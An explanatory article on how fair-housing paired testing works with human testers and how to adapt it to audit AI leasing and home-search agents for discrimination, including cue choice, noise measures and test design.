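# Auditing personal AI agents for discrimination in housing and consumer transactions

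## Personal AI agents and the law against discrimination

A personal AI agent is an AI system that a person, its user, has authorised to act for them, for example by searching, sending messages, negotiating or paying. Its developer is the company that builds the model or the product. In 2026, people in the United States began using these agents for parts of their home search, when many landlords and sellers were already using AI systems to handle enquiries. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in renting and selling homes. Auditing an agent for discrimination means using controlled comparisons to find out whether it treats people worse because of their race, a disability, their children or another legally protected trait. Fair housing groups have run such comparisons on human landlords and estate agents for decades, and the methods for auditing AI agents are based on theirs.

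### What the products do

An AI agent can answer questions and draft text like a chatbot, but it also carries out tasks. In the email example in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot helps to word a reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

Muse, the agent in that report, became available to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. The user states a goal, and Muse draws up a plan and carries it out by itself. Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for the user. It can also order groceries or call a company's customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

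OpenAI launched its competitor, Dots, three weeks later, and *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects to it (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026), and the user sets its goals and the limits on what it may do unasked. At first only Pro subscribers could have one, but OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan on 2 December. With this change, dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus users in the United States can pay for purchases inside ChatGPT if they approve each one (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). One of the everyday jobs OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is watching several websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences.

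Some listing services can meanwhile be used inside chatbots. According to the owner of Apartments.com, in CoStar Group's *OpenAI Features Apartments.com in GPT-6 Astra Apartment-Hunting Demo* (2026), renters have been able since August 2026 to use the site within ChatGPT to describe a home in ordinary language, compare buildings, write to the property manager and book a tour. Zillow also has an app in ChatGPT. Realtor.com instead put a conversational search, built with Google's Gemini model, on its own site. Brown (2026) reported in *Realtor.com Launches RealAssist Conversational Home-Search Experience* that it guides buyers from the first search to closing.

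It is unclear how far people will delegate a decision as large as choosing a home. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents*, reports that Zillow's chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, expects most people to keep house hunting for themselves even as they let agents cancel their subscriptions. Wacksman has a stake in the answer, since Zillow makes most of its money when shoppers on its site connect with partner estate agents and with its mortgage business. He may well be right about the final choice of a home, but that would matter less than it seems, because an agent that only draws up the shortlist already determines which homes its user considers.

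### Who the agent acts for

A seeker-side agent acts for someone who wants to rent or buy. Examples are a dot that watches apartment sites and Muse when it negotiates the price of a second-hand bicycle. If such an agent discriminates, it may harm its own user, who gets a narrower list of neighbourhoods or a worse deal than another user would have got with the same request.

A provider-side agent acts for a landlord, host or seller, and can harm the strangers who contact it. The software company EliseAI runs a leasing agent in Zillow's rental listings that answers questions and schedules tours, and Zillow offers it at no extra charge to partners with more than 450 units. In September EliseAI added Apollo, an agent for property managers that handles tasks from leasing enquiries to repair orders, according to Commercial Observer's *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo*. Tenants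 also deal with these systems after they move in, and Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, spoke to one tenant who just wanted help from a human. Individual sellers on Facebook Marketplace can have Meta's AI suggest a price based on similar items nearby and draft and send replies to buyers, a feature that Meta (2026) introduced in March.

When both parties delegate, two agents deal with each other. Muse can already write to a seller for its user, and Meta's auto-reply can answer for the seller, so one company's software can handle both sides of the exchange. No one has yet documented a case of two agents settling a lease, and for now the arrangement is mostly a problem to prepare for. It is harder to audit because a worse outcome can come from what the seeker's agent disclosed, how the landlord's agent responded, or the combination of the two.

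With some products, it is hard to tell whether the agent works for the renter or the landlord. The Apartments.com app takes instructions from the renter, but CoStar Group also presents it to landlords who advertise on the site as a new source of "highly engaged prospects". The EliseAI agent inside a Zillow listing looks like a feature of the website, so a renter could easily miss that it works for the building's management.

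### What the law protects, and against what

The Fair Housing Act covers seven protected characteristics: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which usually means having children under 18 at home. The act prohibits refusing to rent or sell, offering different terms, harassment, and steering based on any of these characteristics. It does not cover age or poverty. Congress assembled the list from 1968 to 1988, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a language-model audit for the National Fair Housing Alliance.

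The federal list also omits source of income, which refers to how a tenant pays. Disputes over it are mostly about housing vouchers (often called Section 8), a subsidy under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. Some states and cities forbid landlords to turn tenants away for using vouchers. A leasing chatbot's statement that a building takes no vouchers can therefore break the law in one city but comply with the landlord's local obligations in another. An agent that works nationwide has to apply the correct rule for each address.

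The act is also limited to housing. A buyer whose agent gets a worse price for a used car has to rely on other statutes, such as Section 1981, which dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race.

Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking the rule against discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. It would be disparate treatment, for example, if a leasing agent offered a tour to an enquirer with a typically white name but told one with a typically Black name that the same flat was taken.

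Disparate impact is an unjustified and disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Suppose a landlord instructs an agent to decline any household with more people than bedrooms. The rule shuts out families with children far more often than other households. If the landlord has no good reason for it, it may be unlawful even though nobody meant to exclude children. Disparate impact is less settled in law than disparate treatment. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for housing in 2015, but the federal housing department proposed in 2026 to withdraw its regulation on the subject.

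An AI system can base decisions on a protected trait and, at the same time, produce results that disadvantage a group. Samad and colleagues point out that an auditor can test whether the system directly uses the trait, or a stand-in that correlates with it, and can separately measure how its results affect each group when those inputs are absent.

Steering is directing home seekers towards or away from areas or buildings because of a protected characteristic. In the classic example, an estate agent shows Black buyers houses in mostly Black districts and shows white buyers with the same budget houses in mostly white ones. The agent doesn't refuse anyone a home, and the buyers may be happy with the service. An AI search assistant steers users if it returns different postcodes for the same request depending on the user's race.

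### One rental, from search to lease

Owners and renters now use software at most stages of renting. A 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described digital tools for advertising, touring, leasing and managing building finances, some of which used algorithms and AI. The following example illustrates where unequal treatment can enter. A mother of two who pays with a housing voucher asks her agent for a two-bedroom flat within half an hour of her job. The building she eventually applies to has its own leasing agent.

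Her agent first decides which listings she sees. It may hold a good deal of information about her that she didn't include in this request, since such agents record their users' preferences and work across their connected apps. If it drops the lively district near her office because she has two children, she won't find out that the district was within her budget. Someone scrolling through a website can still find the low-ranked flats, whereas the user of an agent gets five results and a friendly explanation. GAO's *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025) warned about a cruder version of this problem, in which an assistant filters on a user's search terms without recognising that they refer to race or another protected trait.

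Next, the agent contacts the leasing offices on its list. Automating their replies could plausibly make this stage fairer. EliseAI says that leasing offices miss 28% of calls and that more than half of enquiries arrive outside business hours. An employee working through the backlog can choose to call back only the callers who sound like the tenants they prefer. Software that answers everyone immediately removes that opportunity, but it returns if the software handles only routine questions and passes those about vouchers or wheelchair ramps to an employee who replies days later. The home seeker's agent can also make discrimination easier. If its first message mentions a voucher or children when nobody asked, it gives the landlord or the leasing software a basis for sorting applicants.

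A renter's conversation with a leasing agent may affect whether they apply for an apartment and sign a lease. According to EliseAI, renters who used its leasing agent in Zillow listings between October 2025 and April 2026 were on average 43% more likely to apply than those who did not, and 24% more likely to sign a lease. Part of that gap is probably self-selection, since people who are serious about an apartment ask more questions about it. Even if the true effect is much smaller, a discouraging chat would still harm the renter.

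Auditors can next compare what the landlord's agent asks different applicants and how it explains the rules to them. It might tell one applicant that the building wants proof of income and list the acceptable documents, but tell another only that income requirements apply. In *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, the law firm Spencer Fane warns housing providers that leasing chatbots with generative AI can produce this sort of difference even under one consistent policy, because their answers depend on phrasing, follow-up questions and how the system interprets the enquiry. Uneven questioning can also do harm. If an agent asks some applicants who will be living in the flat, and others only when they would like to move in, it collects information about children only from the first group.

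The landlord and renter then settle the terms of the lease, including the rent, deposit, fees and length. Many landlords already use software to set rents, and GAO notes that it may price by postcode instead of by the condition of the building, and may leave renters less room to negotiate. Where renters can negotiate, a seeker-side agent that presses for a lower deposit for some users and accepts the first offer for others produces unequal terms, even if the landlord does nothing to cause them.

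Last, the landlord accepts or rejects the application, often based on a report or score from a tenant-screening company. This stage has drawn the most enforcement so far. Federal agencies have acted against companies that screened out tenants using inaccurate or outdated data. But the mother of two could have been excluded at any of the four earlier stages, and a landlord's record of accepted and rejected applicants doesn't include people who never applied.

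### Why the person affected rarely notices

Nearly everything in that story would look normal to her. She would expect to wait two days for a reply from an industry that misses more than a quarter of its calls. The delay becomes evidence of discrimination only when compared with the four-minute reply to a childless applicant with the same budget, which she has no way of seeing. The same is true of a deposit of two months' rent or a shortlist with nothing north of the river. This kind of discrimination is a difference in how two people are treated, and each of them sees only their own treatment.

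Discrimination was already hard for an applicant to detect when all the parties were human, and delegating to an agent makes it harder. She no longer reads the exchange with the leasing office unless she looks for it. Ortiz reports that OpenAI's new activity view lets users follow, stop or redirect what their agents, called dots, are doing in the background. This helps with errors, but it doesn't let users compare their dot with anyone else's. The landlord may know no more than the applicant does. Spencer Fane observes that a housing provider could once supervise its leasing staff, but loses sight of these early conversations when an outside vendor's system conducts them. If the applicant is rejected, she may not be able to understand the decision. TechInformed, covering GAO's work on rental technology, reported that both renters and owners might struggle to understand or explain algorithm-driven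 decisions.

The established remedy is to create the missing comparison with a paired test. Two testers who match in everything relevant except one protected characteristic approach the same provider, and the organisers compare how the provider treats them. For instance, a testing group might send a leasing agent two enquiries about the same flat, with the same income and moving date, only one of which mentions a child. Spencer Fane warns its clients that automated systems are especially well suited to such tests, because testers can start a conversation as often as they like, from anywhere, and keep a verbatim transcript of each. However, the variability that the firm describes makes the results harder to interpret. Two enquirers who do not differ in any relevant way may also get different answers, so different treatment in a single pair is weak evidence of discrimination.

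## How paired testing works with human testers

Scholars and community groups began running paired tests on housing providers in the 1950s (Oh and Yinger, 2015, *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*). Fair housing groups refined the method to catch providers who broke the law, and researchers adopted it to measure how common discrimination was. Enforcement tests and research tests still follow much the same procedure.

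### The procedure

The organisers first decide whom to test. A fair housing group often starts from a complaint. If a renter reports that a building turned her away, the group sends testers there to see whether it happens again. A researcher studying a whole market needs a sample, but *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) points out that no reliable list exists of all vacant homes, or of all the people letting them. The 1989 national study therefore drew advertisements at random from the Sunday newspapers of 25 metropolitan areas. This was practical, but the homes in the newspapers may not have been typical of those available.

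*Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how the Urban Institute, a research organisation that supervised more than 13,000 paired tests from 2011, chose and trained its testers. Nobody with a job or close relative in the housing industry could take part. Coordinators paired people of the same sex and similar age, and tried to match temperaments so that an outgoing tester was not paired with a reserved one. Recruits received five or six hours of training and completed a full practice test. Later studies capped the number of tests per person so that one tester's quirks would not skew the results.

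For each test, both testers receive fictional profiles that list a household, job, employer's address and income. The coordinator makes the two profiles nearly identical, with incomes that suit the advertised home. In the national studies and in most enforcement tests, the minority tester gets slightly better finances, so that a landlord who treats that tester worse can't cite income as the reason.

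The testers contact the provider separately. Coordinators keep the interval short, because a flat can be let within an afternoon, but not so short that two similar enquiries look suspicious. Most studies also randomise who goes first. In the first national study, in 1977, however, Black testers always went first when asking about rentals, and white testers when asking about homes for sale. Since the second visitor is more likely to find the home gone, this order probably hid some discrimination in the rental results and exaggerated it in the sales results.

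During the visit, each tester asks about the advertised home and then about similar homes, without stating preferences that would narrow the agent's suggestions. Afterwards, each fills in a form and writes a narrative without talking to the other, and a coordinator debriefs them separately. Someone who made neither visit then compares the two accounts using criteria fixed in advance. For example, the tester who saw more homes might count as better treated. For rents and other continuous quantities, the organisers usually set a margin within which they regard treatment as equal.

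Organisers disagree about how much to tell testers. Some say only that the study is about how people market housing. In the national studies of 1989 and 2000, organisers explained the real purpose, partly because recruits could see the racial mix of the training group and would have guessed it. They also wanted to prepare the 2000 testers for incidents like one in 1989, when an estate agent watched a Black tester get out of a car, then jumped into another car and drove off. But testers who expect discrimination may unconsciously behave in ways that provoke it.

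### Visits, letters and repeat tests

Visits are expensive, so many researchers now use correspondence tests, which are paired tests done in writing. The researcher signals the protected characteristic through a name or a statement in an email and records the reply. Researchers can randomly assign names to emails, which they can't do with a human tester's race, and this removes any difference in manner or appearance between the two enquirers. However, an email test usually shows only whether the landlord replied or offered a viewing, not what would have happened at the viewing.

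Written tests don't need pairs. A researcher can send each landlord a single email with a randomly chosen name and compare reply rates by name across thousands of landlords. This makes landlords less likely to notice the test, but the researcher needs a larger sample and can't say how any one landlord would have treated an enquirer with a different name.

Enforcement groups and researchers differ mainly in how they distribute their tests. An enforcement group investigating one provider may send several pairs to the same office, because a repeated difference is hard to attribute to chance. US law also allows testers to sue in their own right in some circumstances. A researcher studying a market is better off testing a thousand providers once each than one provider a thousand times. The average can be reliable even though each result is weak evidence about that provider.

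### Gross and net measures

After scoring the pairs, researchers summarise them in two ways. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester came off better. The net measure subtracts the tests that went the other way:

net measure = share of tests favouring the white tester − share favouring the minority tester

In the 2012 national study, white renters were treated better than Black renters in 28.4% of tests and worse in 19.6%. The gross measure was therefore 28.4%, and the net measure was 8.8 percentage points.

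The gross measure tends to overstate discrimination because it includes bad luck. In one test from that study, an agent showed a white tester two flats, and two hours later told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. The agent may have discriminated, or somebody may have rented the flats in between. Bad luck should affect white testers about as often as minority testers, so subtracting the tests in which the white tester was treated worse removes its effect from the average.

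Subtracting the reversed cases understates discrimination if race also caused some of them. For example, an estate agent might show white buyers homes only in white districts and Black buyers homes only in Black districts. If the researcher samples equally from both kinds of district, half the tests favour the white tester and half favour the Black tester. The net measure is then zero, although the agent discriminated in every test. Researchers therefore generally treat the net measure as a lower bound on discrimination against the minority group.

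A "sandwich test", as Ross calls it, measures luck more directly by sending two white testers and one minority tester to the same provider. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so the frequency of such differences shows how much treatment varies by chance. The researcher subtracts that figure from the gross measure, instead of assuming that every reversed case was luck. The third tester adds expense, and researchers have rarely paid for one.

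### What the tests found in housing

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has commissioned a national study about once a decade. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester asked about a recently advertised home that both could clearly afford.

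Almost everyone who asked for an appointment got one, and providers nearly always told both testers about at least one home. The differences were in how many homes the testers heard about and saw.

| Compared with equally qualified white testers | Homes the provider mentioned | Homes the provider showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
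| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Discrimination was much more blatant in 1977. In 30% of rental tests that year, only the white tester was told the advertised flat was available, and the net measure was 19 points. By 2012 the gross figure had fallen to 5% and the net figure to zero, according to Oh and Yinger, but minority testers were still told about fewer homes.

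Turner and colleagues think their figures probably understate total discrimination, because their testers were unusually low-risk prospects and the tests ended before anyone applied, sought a mortgage or negotiated a lease. Independent coders judged each tester's race from a name, a voice recording and a photograph, and testers whose race was easier to identify faced more discrimination.

Some studies also record what happens after the viewing. In *Assessing Strategies to Combat Housing Discrimination in New York City*, Fang, Guess and Humphreys (2014) sent a Black, a Hispanic and a white tester to the same rental listings. Among landlords and brokers who had received no warning message from the city, white testers got an offer in 11.8% of cases and Hispanic testers in 6.1%. Black testers also got offers less often than white testers, but the difference was smaller and could have been due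 to chance.

The best-known recent investigation is Newsday's *Long Island Divided* (2019), for which 25 testers with hidden cameras posed as buyers and met 93 estate agents in the suburbs east of New York City. One of the reporters told WBUR (2019) that they ran over 100 tests and included 86 in their results. Of these, 39 paired a Black tester with a white one, 31 a Hispanic tester with a white one, and 16 an Asian tester with a white one. Two fair housing experts reviewed the evidence separately, and Newsday cited an agent only if both saw signs of a violation.

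By that standard, minority testers received unequal treatment in 40% of the tests. The rate was 49% for Black testers, 39% for Hispanic testers and 19% for Asian testers. Agents gave Black testers 26 listings on average and their white partners 39, while Hispanic testers and their partners each got 42. In 21 tests, the agents' choice of areas suggested steering. One agent told a Black customer that residents of Brentwood, a mostly Hispanic and Black community, were "the nicest people", but advised the paired white customer to look into gang violence there. In seven tests, agents required something of the minority buyer, such as a mortgage preapproval, that they did not require of the white one, and no agent did the reverse.

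Newsday's 49% isn't comparable with HUD's net figures because it is a gross measure, which counts only the tests in which the minority tester came off worse. HUD's gross measure for Black buyers was 40.7%, but Black buyers came off better in 30.9% of the tests, which left a net measure of 9.8 points. Even the two gross figures aren't strictly comparable, because HUD applied fixed criteria and Newsday relied on expert judgement. Experts can dismiss trivial differences that a fixed rule would count, but Newsday's experts knew each tester's race and reviewed only tests that had already looked unequal to the reporters. Newsday's hidden-camera footage is strong evidence about particular conversations, but its overall percentages are weaker evidence. Newsday also tested each agent only once, and it cautioned that a single comparison offers little insight into an agent's general conduct.

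### Cars and holiday lets

Paired tests can also measure price discrimination, which can happen without a seller refusing anyone. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to 153 new-car dealerships around Chicago. A white man and one other tester visited each dealership and bargained separately for the same model, using the same script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men. The gap was about $400 for Black women and about $90 for white women. Ayres and Siegelman suspected that dealers were guessing how much each kind of customer would pay, although their data did not firmly support any one explanation. Their study is probably the closest human precedent for testing an AI agent that haggles.

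Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky tested Airbnb hosts in writing for *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017). They sent booking requests to about 6,400 hosts in five US cities from guest profiles that differed only by name. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with typically white names and 42% from guests with typically Black names, a relative difference of 16%. The gap appeared both among hosts who shared their own homes and among those with several properties. Because each host received only one request, the experiment gives a reliable average gap but can't identify which hosts discriminated.

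### Two objections to the evidence

Siegelman also helped develop the best-known criticism of paired testing. In 1993, he and the economist James Heckman argued that hidden differences between testers could produce a gap in results even when nobody discriminated, or hide discrimination that did occur. They were writing about hiring, but the argument applies to anyone who accepts or rejects applicants.

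Suppose a landlord accepts every applicant whose overall quality reaches a threshold, c. Quality is the sum of X₁, the traits the researcher controls, such as income, and X₂, the traits the researcher doesn't control, such as reliability. The researcher gives both testers the same X₁, but if one comes across as more reliable, the landlord may prefer that tester for reasons unrelated to race. Better matching can reduce this problem, and a correspondence test with identical emails removes differences in how testers come across.

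The difficulty that remains is subtler. Suppose that X₂ has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. If it follows a bell curve around zero, then

probability of acceptance = Φ((X₁ − c) / σ)

where σ is the spread of X₂ in the applicant's group and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, worked through a case in which σ is 1 for white applicants and 1.5 for Black applicants. If both testers' X₁ is one unit above the bar, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 84% for the white tester and 75% for the Black tester. If both are one unit below it, the rates are 16% and 25%, and the gap has reversed. The landlord used the same bar for everyone throughout. A strong applicant fails only if the hidden part is very bad, and a weak one succeeds only if it is very good, and both extremes are more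 common in the group with the wider spread.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), David Neumark accepted that this problem also affects correspondence tests and proposed a correction. It requires the researcher to send out both stronger and weaker applications from each group. In the formula, a wider spread makes acceptance less sensitive to X₁. If better qualifications raise the acceptance rate less for Black applicants than for white ones, the researcher can work out how much wider the spread must be for Black applicants, then check whether a gap remains after accounting for it. The correction assumes that a given qualification adds equally to perceived quality in both groups, which may not always be true.

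In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten existing studies with suitable data. Just over half of the estimates for hiring shrank to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The estimates for rental housing were robust to the correction. Only four of the ten studies were about housing, and only one of those was American, so this isn't conclusive. But it fits Yinger's earlier argument that renting is a simple enough transaction that hidden traits matter little. Landlords ask about income, household and moving date, and a tester's profile covers all of these.

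The other objection is that names differ by social class as well as race, so a typically Black name meant to signal only race may also signal class. In New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But only 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'. A landlord who ignores an email from DaQuan may be reacting to race, presumed poverty or both.

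Choosing names from better-educated families creates a different problem, because people are less likely to recognise those names as Black. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They recognised the Black names most typical of less-educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, but those most typical of educated mothers only 59.5% of the time. If landlords don't recognise a tester's name as Black, the test will understate discrimination. Gaddis points to three similar studies of job applications. The only one that found no racial discrimination had signalled race with typically Black surnames and ordinary or typically white first names.

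Gaddis measured perceived race, not perceived class, so these results don't show that class explains the gaps in earlier studies. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) found that white names brought 50% more calls from employers, and found little evidence that employers were inferring social class. The objection is a good reason to use many names and to state each applicant's job and income, but not to dismiss the findings.

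### When the tested party is software

An auditor with direct access to an AI agent can send it two messages that are identical except for the identity cue, meaning whatever signals the protected characteristic. Human testers cannot be matched this closely, because one may be more nervous or better dressed than the other, or may expect to be treated badly. The order of visits can also affect a test with human testers, whereas an auditor can give two fresh copies of the agent the same list of homes. With enough repetitions, a consistent difference in the agent's answers must come from the cue.

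Names are still an imperfect cue for race. A language model has learned from text written by people, and may associate a name with an income or a level of education just as a landlord might. The auditor can vary the names and state the applicants' finances, but can't make a name signal only race. As in Heckman's example, the size and even the direction of a gap can also depend on how well qualified the applicants are. An audit that uses only wealthy applicants could miss a gap that affects people near the income limit, so it needs profiles at several income levels.

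Chance also affects tests of AI systems. An AI system's answers to the same message vary, and this variation, called replicate noise, inflates a gross measure just as it is inflated when a flat is rented between two testers' visits. The sandwich test is easier to run on an AI system, because the auditor can send the message with the white name twice, or fifty times, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

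Ross notes that paired tests can't detect disparate impact, because both testers face the same rule and get the same answer. This limit applies to tests of software as well as tests of people. A leasing agent that rejects every voucher holder would pass a test that compared a Black voucher holder with a white one.

Much of the extra control also depends on access to a copy of the system. A fair housing group that tests a landlord's live AI leasing agent from outside can't freeze the list of vacant flats, and may not know whether the software remembers an earlier enquiry or whether an employee has taken over the conversation. The group still has to space its messages, randomise their order and repeat the test, as it would with a human letting agent.

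## Designing a paired test for an AI agent

An auditor should settle most of a test's design before sending the first message, because someone who picks the outcomes and comparisons after reading the answers can nearly always find a gap or make one disappear.

### Where the tester stands

To test a provider-side agent, the auditor poses as an applicant and contacts it through a public channel, such as the chat window on a building's website. This is close to a traditional correspondence test. Each invented applicant needs a separate email address and phone number, because leasing software may link a new enquiry to an old one. The auditor saves the whole exchange, including the time of each reply and every question the agent asks. The auditor can't see the landlord's instructions to the agent, so a consistent gap between paired applicants shows that this building's system treats applicants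 unequally, but not whether the cause is the model, the instructions or an employee behind the software.

To test a seeker-side agent, the tester has to act as its user. Unequal treatment may depend on what the agent has stored about its user or read in connected apps, so the auditor prepares seeded accounts, which hold the history of an invented person, instead of using new, empty ones. In an audit about families with children, for example, the auditor opens matched accounts with the same settings and connects each to a mailbox and a calendar. The contents are identical, except that one calendar has school pick-ups where the other has a gym class. The tester then gives each account the same series of ordinary errands, followed by the same request for a two-bedroom flat. If the product lets users view its stored memory, the auditor should check that it mentions the children, because otherwise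 the test may have no cue to family status.

Memory also makes it harder to repeat a test. An agent that has already drawn up a shortlist may reuse it when the tester asks again, so the second answer isn't independent of the first. The auditor therefore needs several accounts for each identity, and should treat the number of accounts, not requests, as the sample size. Comparing two accounts with the same identity and history shows how much treatment varies by chance. Opening these accounts may breach the product's terms of service, which can limit what an outside auditor may lawfully do.

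When two agents deal with each other, the auditor can replace one of them with a script. Fixed landlord replies show how seeker-side agents differ in what they disclose and accept, and fixed enquiries do the same for landlord-side agents. It makes sense to let the two agents negotiate freely only after these tests, when the auditor has some idea of which one produces a gap.

### Choosing the identity cue

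The tester can state the characteristic outright, sign with a name, write in a dialect, mention a housing voucher or leave the information in a stored profile. Many audits of language models use just one such cue and assume the result shows how the model treats the whole group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that different cues often lead to different conclusions.

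The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small, openly available models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways. They added either a name or an explicit label such as "Black male" to a note that imitated a chatbot's memory, rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, or placed a real earlier conversation with someone from the group before the question.

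The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers compared with the same prompt without a cue, then correlated those changes across cues. Lists of typically Black names from different sources changed the answers almost identically (a correlation of about 0.99), although the lists barely overlapped. Names and explicit labels correlated fairly well (0.84), but dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. On average, Black and white versions of the same cue produced more similar answers (0.98) than two different cues for the same group (0.66), so the form of the cue mattered more than the group it signaled.

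The choice of cue changed the conclusions about bias. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite answers about whether Black or white users got the higher salary figure or the more frequent "yes". A single cue pointed the opposite way from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority isn't necessarily right, and a model may really treat a typed dialect one way and a name another.

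Part of the explanation is that models often fail to pick up the cue. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts:

| Cue for a Black user | LLaMA-3.1 inferred "Black" | GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

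An audit that uses only names to signal race and finds no gap is weak evidence that the system treats races equally. It has the same flaw as studies in which landlords or employers didn't recognise the names as Black.

Dialect poses a different problem because it changes the wording of the request as well as signalling race. OLMo2-7B never guessed from dialect that a writer was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it was apparently responding to the language itself. The prompt's reading level also helped predict the answer in all nine combinations. Someone who writes in the dialect gets the worse answer whatever the mechanism, but the auditor can't attribute it to an inference about race.

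Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really use and reporting the result for each cue separately instead of one pooled figure. In rental enquiries, the realistic cue depends on the characteristic. Few people state their race when they ask about a flat, but nearly everyone gives a name, so a name is a more natural cue for race than an explicit statement. Explicit statements are natural for familial status, disability and source of income, because many people mention children, a wheelchair or a voucher that the landlord needs to know about. The study covered one-word and one-number answers to requests for advice, so the size of the disagreements between cues may differ in a long exchange with a leasing agent.

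A voucher needs separate treatment because it legitimately affects which flats suit the renter. An agent can rightly move flats within the voucher's rent limit up the list. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), an audit of housing recommendations, proposed a way to tell such adaptation from worse service. The auditor works out which listings are unbeaten, meaning that no other suitable listing is at least as good on rent, commute and number of bedrooms and better on at least one of them. The agent has adapted to the user if mentioning the voucher shifts its recommendations towards those listings, and has given worse service if it shifts them away.

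A message with no cue may not be a neutral control. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2-7B guessed "white" for nearly every unmarked prompt, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". For the first two models, comparing a Black-cued message with an unmarked one in effect compares Black with white. Including both a white-cued version and an unmarked one is safer. The rest of the text should be identical in all versions, because ordinary prose can also reveal identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés after researchers had removed identifying details.

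### The model or the finished product

Developers build a model into a product through the model's programming interface (API). An auditor can use the same API to send messages directly to the model, or can test the finished product as a customer would.

Lo argues that auditors often confuse testing a finished product with testing the model inside it. A finished product interprets the request, searches an index of listings that outsiders can't see, ranks the results and writes an answer. If it leaves out a cheap flat, the tester can't tell whether the search missed the flat or the model ranked it too low, and may be unable to reproduce the result a week later. Lo therefore tested the models directly through their programming interfaces. For each of 150 invented New York renters, Lo gave the model a request and 120 real listings and asked for the best five. Lo kept the request and listings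 the same and varied the cue: no name, a typically white name, a typically Black name or a voucher. The main run took 6,840 calls to three models and cost less than $48.

This control limits what the test can show. Lo's results don't describe any product on the market, and the fixed list kept the model from choosing neighbourhoods, a choice in which other audits have found steering. Developers also add hidden instructions, filters, memory and search tools to a model, and any of these could create a gap or remove one. A test through the programming interface therefore can't establish whether users of a product built on that model face a gap.

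A fair housing group with a complaint about a particular building should test the product, because it turned the applicant away. A developer who wants to fix a fault needs the interface. An auditor with access to both can start with the product, then send the same messages to the bare model and add the product's components back one at a time until the gap appears.

### Keeping everything else the same

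With the programming interface, the auditor can save a set of listings on one day and use the same copy throughout. The set should include some homes that don't fit the request. In Lo's lists, 80 of the 120 listings narrowly failed one requirement, for instance by being 5–20% over budget, so that the test could show whether a model had ignored the budget. An agent might also discriminate by keeping to one renter's limit but exceeding another's, which an auditor could not detect if every listing were within budget.

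The order of the listings also matters, since a model may favour those near the top. Lo shuffled the list once for each renter and kept that order for every identity and every repeat, so position couldn't explain a difference between two identities. Because each renter had a different shuffle, no position had an advantage across the whole audit.

With a live product, the tester needs the same precautions over timing and order as with a human letting agent. The tester should also save every listing that appears and check afterwards whether a home missing from one shortlist was still available. Running a second pair with the same identity over the same interval shows how much the market alone changes the answers.

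The system may also change during the audit. Model companies generally let developers choose a dated version of a model, and an auditor using the programming interface should pin one and record its exact name. But the developer of a finished product can switch models or rewrite the hidden instructions overnight. An auditor who sends all the enquiries from white-named applicants on Monday and all those from Black-named applicants on Tuesday couldn't tell the effect of such a change from discrimination. Spreading the enquiries from both groups evenly over the audit period solves most of this problem.

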